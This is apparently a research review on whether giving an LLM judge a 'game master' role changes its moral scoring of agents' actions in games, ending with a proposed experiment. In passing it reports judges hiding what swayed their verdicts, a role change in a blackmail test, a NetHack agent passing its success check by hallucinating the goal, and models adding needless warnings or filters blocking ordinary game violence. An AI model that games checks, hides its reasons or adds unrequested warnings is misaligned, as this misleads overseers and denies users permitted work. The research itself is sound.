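A judge's explanation may not reveal the influence of a role. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a sentence about what low or high scores would mean for the model under evaluation, and the share of answers that three judges called unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from one judge found no mention of those consequences. The lack of any matches is suspicious, however, because the keywords included words as common as "consequence" and "production".

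In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with false date labels. They labelled one of two texts as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but both still favoured the text labelled as newer. The judges gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons could easily have been written to justify the choice.

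Neither experiment gave the judge a role, but they do show that if a judge didn't mention its role, that wouldn't mean the role had no influence. A judge that did mention it, for example by writing "as a game master, I see this as part of the puzzle", might be describing its evaluation or just staying in character.

Evidence from models' behaviour is conflicting. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personas to 12 models and compared what the models said about themselves with what they did. An agreeable persona strongly raised the models' agreeableness on a questionnaire. It had no detectable effect on how often they abandoned their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, although agreeable people would be expected to give way more often. This is consistent with the persona changing only what the models reported. But the role of a school principal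 changed behaviour in the blackmail test by Zhou and colleagues. The results may differ partly because a principal has fairly clear views on blackmail, while an agreeable person might still hold firm on a moral question.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use to produce its answer. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the model uses what their probe finds by steering, which means adding the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs. They steered Gemma towards one of two tasks and away from the other, and reversing the direction raised the chance that it chose a given task from about 1% to 99%. Steering worked under every persona they tried. They could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which is hard to explain if the probe measures only obedience to the persona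 prompt.

The probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering Qwen had almost no effect. The swing in choices was 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, in a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Even in Gemma, removing the probe's direction from the activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. Gemma can evidently use the information in this direction when researchers amplify it, but it doesn't need the direction to choose.

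None of these researchers probed a moral judge in the role of game master. Kozlowski and colleagues studied the most similar subject matter, but with political identities, and Wang and colleagues studied the most similar task, but with search results. A direct test would have a judge score the stolen lamp and several hundred other acts, both with no role and as a game master, and would take readings from a moral probe at the description of each act and just before the score. It would also include a condition with no role in which the judge is told to subtract four points from every score. That instruction changes only the report, so if the probe's reading shifted as much under that instruction as it did for the game master, the probe would be tracking the number the model was about to give.

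## Whether "you are a game master" separates play from real-world ethics

A judge that scores an agent's conduct in a game can consider both whether an action advances the game and whether it would be ethical in real life. If a puzzle requires the agent to take a neighbour's lamp, taking it is a good move and also theft. Someone who opens the prompt with "you are a game master" presumably hopes that the judge will give more weight to advancing the game.

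No published experiment seems to have compared a judge's moral scores with and without a game-master or referee role. The closest evidence comes from games with moral labels, models that run games, and tests of how agents behave when a choice looks like a game.

### Moral labels kept apart from points

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test of moral conduct built from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying or trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, so trying and failing to steal a lamp would count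 as a 1.

The games' points were separate from these labels, and the two often conflicted. In walkthroughs that human experts wrote to reach the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

An action counted as immoral if it had a bad side, even if something else outweighed it. Stealing a lamp was therefore labelled immoral whether or not the puzzle justified the theft. Two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. But they worked from a shared list of examples, and they might have agreed less about whether each act was wrong overall.

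The researchers also built an "artificial conscience" from RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on everyday moral scenarios. Its input was only the word "I" followed by the action, such as "I steal the lamp", with no role and no mention of a game. When its score passed a threshold, the system subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which nearly banned the action. The average immorality per episode (the sum of the degrees) fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, although the paper's text gives the drop as 64%.

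The agents' progress barely changed, from 3.68% of the available points to 3.64%, but it was low to begin with. The researchers started the agents at five places in each game, up to 80% of the way through an expert walkthrough, and from each place the agents earned only a few percent of the remaining points. The agents therefore probably solved few of the puzzles that require a terrible act. The expert walkthroughs finished every game and had an average immorality of 14.12, even though they included few unnecessary immoral acts. An agent whose judge penalised every immoral act in a game as heavily as a real one would probably learn not to finish.

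*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) keeps the same separation. It steers agents in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games with separate annotations for points, achievements, ethical violations and power-seeking.

### Models that run the game

In recent systems, "game master" can refer to several jobs. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) explains that in Concordia, a framework for simulating social situations, the game master tracks the state of the world and turns the actions that characters describe into outcomes. It decides, for example, whether a character gets a lamp, but does not need to decide whether taking it was wrong. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts this kind of arbiter with a judge that checks a character's behaviour against criteria written by the game's designer.

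*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models, a game master and a judge. The game master writes the story and controls the enemies. The judge reads each player's input and the game state, then either accepts the input or rejects it with a reason. Nine experienced players tried the system, and all had at least one action rejected. Six found the rejections mostly legitimate, and six said the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around.

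The judge's task was to check whether an action fitted the rules, story and theme of a fantasy game, but in two of its mistakes it applied assumptions from outside the game. It stopped a female character from exploring a dungeon alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do the same. It also refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, because ghosts are not physical. Berlaimont and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They also did not vary the judge's role or collect moral scores, so their study cannot show whether calling the judge a game master would have helped.

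Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, ran a larger test of rule-keeping. In Call of Cthulhu, a horror game, players must roll dice when an action is risky. The researchers wrote 5,376 player statements with the help of three models, had human game masters check them, and then asked 22 models whether each action required a roll.

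On average, the models let 9.26% of the risky actions succeed without a dice roll. Plausible but irrelevant reasoning was the most effective way to persuade a model to skip the roll. GPT-5.4 made mistakes on 8.33% of plainly worded statements and on 43.14% of statements that included an argument such as "since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up". A player who argued that the neighbour would never miss the lamp might sway a model's moral judgment in the same way.

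All 22 models received the same system prompt, so the results compare models rather than roles. The only sign of real-world caution was that the five Claude models declined to rule on 43 of roughly 26,900 statements, and most of those 43 involved the Medicine skill.

A game master's strictness can also change while its role stays the same. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024), GPT-4 ran a fantasy game with different tools. With no tools and no running record of the game, it quoted the rules and corrected players more often, which made it seem stricter whether or not the corrections were valid. With only a tool for rolling dice, it often let players make unrealistic moves. Seven people rated the responses for consistency, reliability and interest, but not for moral judgment.

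*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. A program checked whether models followed the rules of a game, and GPT-4o scored how interesting the story was. These systems show that a model can run a game reasonably well, though its grasp of the rules is imperfect, but they don't show how it would judge the theft.

### Role, framing and criteria

Prompts for judging games often combine three instructions, each of which leaves different questions unanswered: the judge's role, the fictional setting of the events, and the criteria for gaining or losing points.

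| Instruction | Open question about the lamp theft | Open question about a killing in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Role: "you are a game master" | Should the judge reward clever play, or respond as the robbed villagers would? | Is the judge scoring the tactics or the character's conduct? |
| Framing: "this happens in a game" | Does a wrong count if it happens only within the story? | Is killing an imaginary soldier harmless, or just less bad? |
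| Criteria: "score only progress under the rules" | Do the village's laws belong to the rules? | Does it matter if the soldier had already surrendered? |

The game master role is the vaguest of the three. A human game master might enjoy the theft as a solution to the puzzle and then send a guard after the thief. Both responses fit the role, and they would lead to different scores.

The game-master framing implies that no real neighbour has lost anything. If wrongness depends only on harm to real people, the theft seems not to be wrong. But a developer might use the game to test whether an agent steals when stealing is rewarded. The theft would then matter because of what the agent may do elsewhere, so the neighbour being fictional would not excuse it.

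The criteria leave the least room for interpretation, but they still require some. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that had to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeons of NetHack, a fantasy adventure game. The agent learned to stay near the start, eat a hallucinogenic corpse and hallucinate the oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted this. Every step was legal, and whether it counts as progress depends on what the designer meant by "progress".

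Scoring criteria can decide whether the same killing counts for or against an agent. In *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), models play android characters in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one scene, an android can shoot another android in exchange for information. The researchers scored shooting +1 for harmlessness, because the information would help protect humans, and refusing −1. A scale that counted harm to androids could reverse those scores without any change to the model's role.

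A judge of conduct may not need a role. The prompt in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) begins with the agent's action history, followed by a scale from 0 to 5. An agent should score at least 3 if it puts its performance target ahead of the ethical or safety constraints in its instructions. Under a rule like this, the score for the lamp theft would depend mostly on whether the agent's instructions had ruled out stealing. A designer who wants to excuse theft in games could add a sentence saying so to the scale, which would be much clearer than relying on "game master" to imply it.

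### What a game setting does to moral choices

Models don't reliably set real-world concerns aside, even when a question is explicitly about a game. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) quotes a model's answer to a question about how to obliterate a city in a board game. The model discussed strategy but also warned that representing the destruction of real cities in a game can be problematic. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes a related problem with content filters, which can block the battles that fantasy games normally contain.

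A role may not remove these concerns either. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing when they play villains. A game master is a much milder role and could be easier for a model to play. These examples also involve models that write, and a judge that only gives a number might behave differently.

Evidence from agents suggests that a game setting can also weaken moral restraint. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested nine models in social dilemmas, where an agent can gain at the expense of others. The models acted least morally when they saw the bare game and more morally when the same choice involved privacy, green production or contractual reporting. But the added context also gave the models information about what was at stake, so the difference may have little to do with whether they thought the situation was real.

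Matched prompts can help, but they have to match closely. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two versions of the prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs. One presents it as a game with the options "cooperate" and "defect". The other drops the word "game" and replaces "defect" with "exploit the other person for personal gain", which changes both the setting and the moral language. A test of the lamp theft should use the same verb in both versions, since "takes" and "steals" could produce different scores on their own.

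Li and colleagues found that nine of 12 models made significantly different choices in the full game scenes than in text-only versions. The effect is large, but the full scenes added images, dialogue and a memory of earlier events, any of which could explain it. The models were also choosing their own actions rather than judging someone else's, as an evaluator does.

The mood of the setting needs a separate control. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text before models judged people's behaviour. Negative text generally made the models more disapproving. For Gemma-3-4B, it raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone by 7.10% compared with no added text and by 4.45% compared with neutral text. A description of a dark, corpse-filled cellar might therefore make a model judge the theft of a lamp more harshly, which could offset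 any leniency caused by the word "game".

### When a change in score changes the agent's behaviour

If the judge's scores serve as a reward, a role prompt's effect on the agent depends on which actions' scores it changes. Suppose a role lowers the reward for every step by the same amount, c. An episode of T steps then loses c × T in total. If all episodes have the same length, they all lose the same amount, so the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) stays the same.

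The best policy also stays the same over an endless horizon. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the total loss is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every policy loses 10 points, so their order doesn't change.

This no longer holds when the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. If it gains a point per step instead, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

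A uniformly harsher judge could encourage theft. Suppose that finishing the game is worth 20 points. The agent can earn the money for a lamp and finish in 10 steps, or steal one and finish in 4, with a 5-point penalty for the theft. The honest route scores 20 and the theft 15. If the judge also takes off one point at every step, the honest route scores 10 and the theft 11, so the agent starts to steal because stealing takes fewer steps.

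Rewards for progress carry a similar risk. Potential-based reward shaping, a standard method, gives each state of the game a value and rewards the agent for moving to a better one. Moving back loses the same amount, so without discounting (γ = 1) the extra reward over an episode is the value of the last state minus the value of the first. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes never end or always end in a state worth zero. If time can run out while the agent is in a high-value state, the agent keeps the extra reward, and the best policy may change. A game master that scored progress could therefore lead an agent to stop at a promising spot.

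A role is more likely to change some scores than all of them. Opening an unlocked door already gets a wrongness score of 0, and a lenient judge can't go any lower. The change falls on the acts that have something to forgive, where it can reverse a choice directly:

| Theft worth 5 game points | Penalty | Net reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judge | 8 | −3 | Leave the lamp |
| More lenient judge | 4 | +1 | Take the lamp |

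The agent's choice changes only if the penalty crosses 5. A fall from 20 to 8 would change nothing, while a fall from 5.5 to 4.5 would lead the agent to steal. The average change in score, which most role experiments report, is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice changes. If each point of wrongness subtracts one game point, the lamp scores of 6 with no role and 2 as a game master also lie on opposite sides of 5.

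A developer could undo some of these changes by giving the judge's score more weight. Doubling the weight restores the agent's choices if the role halves every penalty, but no single weight will restore all of those choices if the role lowers penalties only for acts that help the player.

The results from the text adventures fit this reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5 points for each act they had labeled immoral. Immorality fell from 3.13 to 1.26, and the near-ban of 10 reduced it to 0.13. Progress was about the same (3.64% and 3.52%). The penalties differed in more than size, since the smaller one was part of the reward the agent learned from, while the near-ban applied directly when the agent chose an action.

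*Motif* shows how strongly a judge's prompt can shape an agent. A Llama 2 chat model compared pairs of NetHack messages, and the researchers turned its preferences into a reward. Adding the instruction to "prefer agents that engage in combat", which gave the judge a criterion without changing its role, raised the number of monsters killed by 150%. When the task was to find the oracle, a reworded prompt with almost the same meaning led the agent to go down into the dungeon instead of hallucinating.

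Training doesn't average out that kind of wording effect. An agent may receive thousands of scores, which smooths out random variation, but they usually all come from one prompt, so any bias in its wording stays in the reward throughout training.

Klissarov and colleagues also found that their agents were less likely to kill their pets. Pets help the player in NetHack, so the judge may have favored sparing them because it is good play, because of kindness carried over from its training, or both. A moral experiment needs acts for which kindness and good play would lead to different judgments.

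### The missing experiment

The experiment would vary the role, framing and criteria independently. The judge would give each act a penalty from 0 to 10 under every combination of these conditions:

| Part of the prompt | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Role | None; game master; referee; gardener |
| Framing | Not stated; in a game; in real life |
| Criteria | Penalise wrongdoing; penalise only breaches of the game's rules; penalise what would be wrong if everyone involved were real |

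This makes 36 combinations. Each would have 20 matched wordings, to separate the combinations' effects from wording noise. With 300 acts, each judge model would give 216,000 verdicts. That is a large number, but Laddha and colleagues collected about 4.5 million from five judges.

A hundred of the acts would be harmless, such as opening a door; a hundred would be contestable, such as taking the lamp; and a hundred would be grave, such as murdering a shopkeeper in bed. We need the harmless acts to detect a shift that affects every step. Many acts should come in two versions, one that helps the player and one that doesn't.

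Each act also needs two human labels. Experienced players would rate how good a move it is in the game, and a separate group would rate how wrong it would be in real life, so that one rating doesn't influence the other. In ABHBench, three of the researchers rated every option on separate dimensions and agreed closely (a Fleiss' κ of 0.878, where 1 is perfect), so such labels are feasible. People who hadn't designed the scale would probably agree less.

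The researchers should keep the acts on which people disagree. The Call of Cthulhu test included only scenarios where several game masters agreed about the roll, and left out social skills such as persuasion because rulings on them vary. That makes sense for a test of rules, but here it would remove most of the disputed acts, whose scores a role seems most likely to change.

A simple formula can then describe the judge in each condition:

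penalty = a + b × W − g × M

W is the human rating of real-world wrongness and M is the rating of merit in the game. Changing a moves every penalty by the same amount, while b and g are the weights the judge gives to W and M. The table gives invented scores for a judge with no role (a = 0, b = 1, g = 0) and for two ways a game-master role might change that judge.

| Act | W | M | No role | More lenient (a = −4) | Merit counts (g = 0.5) |
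|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the lamp the puzzle requires | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Killing a bandit who attacks | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Stealing a spoon that has no use | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Killing a sleeping shopkeeper for a few coins | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The pointless theft of the spoon is the best test of the two explanations, because the scores for the lamp and the bandit would fall by the same amount under both. If the penalty for the spoon fell as well, that would suggest that a role changes how strict the evaluator is overall. If penalties fell mainly for useful acts, that would suggest that a role brings values with it. The shopkeeper is a weaker test because its score of 9 is so close to the top of the scale.

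Testing the view that a role adds no competence requires a different comparison. When the judge's criterion is real-world wrongness, its penalties should follow the W ratings, and researchers can check whether any role brings them closer to those ratings. They could also test knowledge of the rules by giving judges Chen and colleagues' Call of Cthulhu statements with and without a game-master role. If the role made no difference to accuracy in either test, that would support the view.

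A fourth possible result is that the role matters only because "you are a game master" reveals that there is a game. The role would then lower the penalty for the lamp when the prompt doesn't state the setting, but have no further effect when every prompt states that the theft takes place in a game. Pairing the game master role with a real theft tests this explanation. If the judge is still lenient, the role must do more than indicate that the theft is fictional.

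The criteria might also make the role irrelevant. If the instruction "penalise only breaches of the game's rules" produced the same scores under every role, a designer could leave the role out. This needs testing too, because the ghost and the arrow suggest that a judge won't always follow such an instruction.

Finally, the researchers could assign game points to each act and count how often changing the role moves the penalty from below those points to above them, or from above to below. This would show how many of the agent's choices should reverse, without training an agent under all 36 combinations. They could then train agents on the two or three prompts that differ most and check whether those agents leave the lamp in the kitchen.
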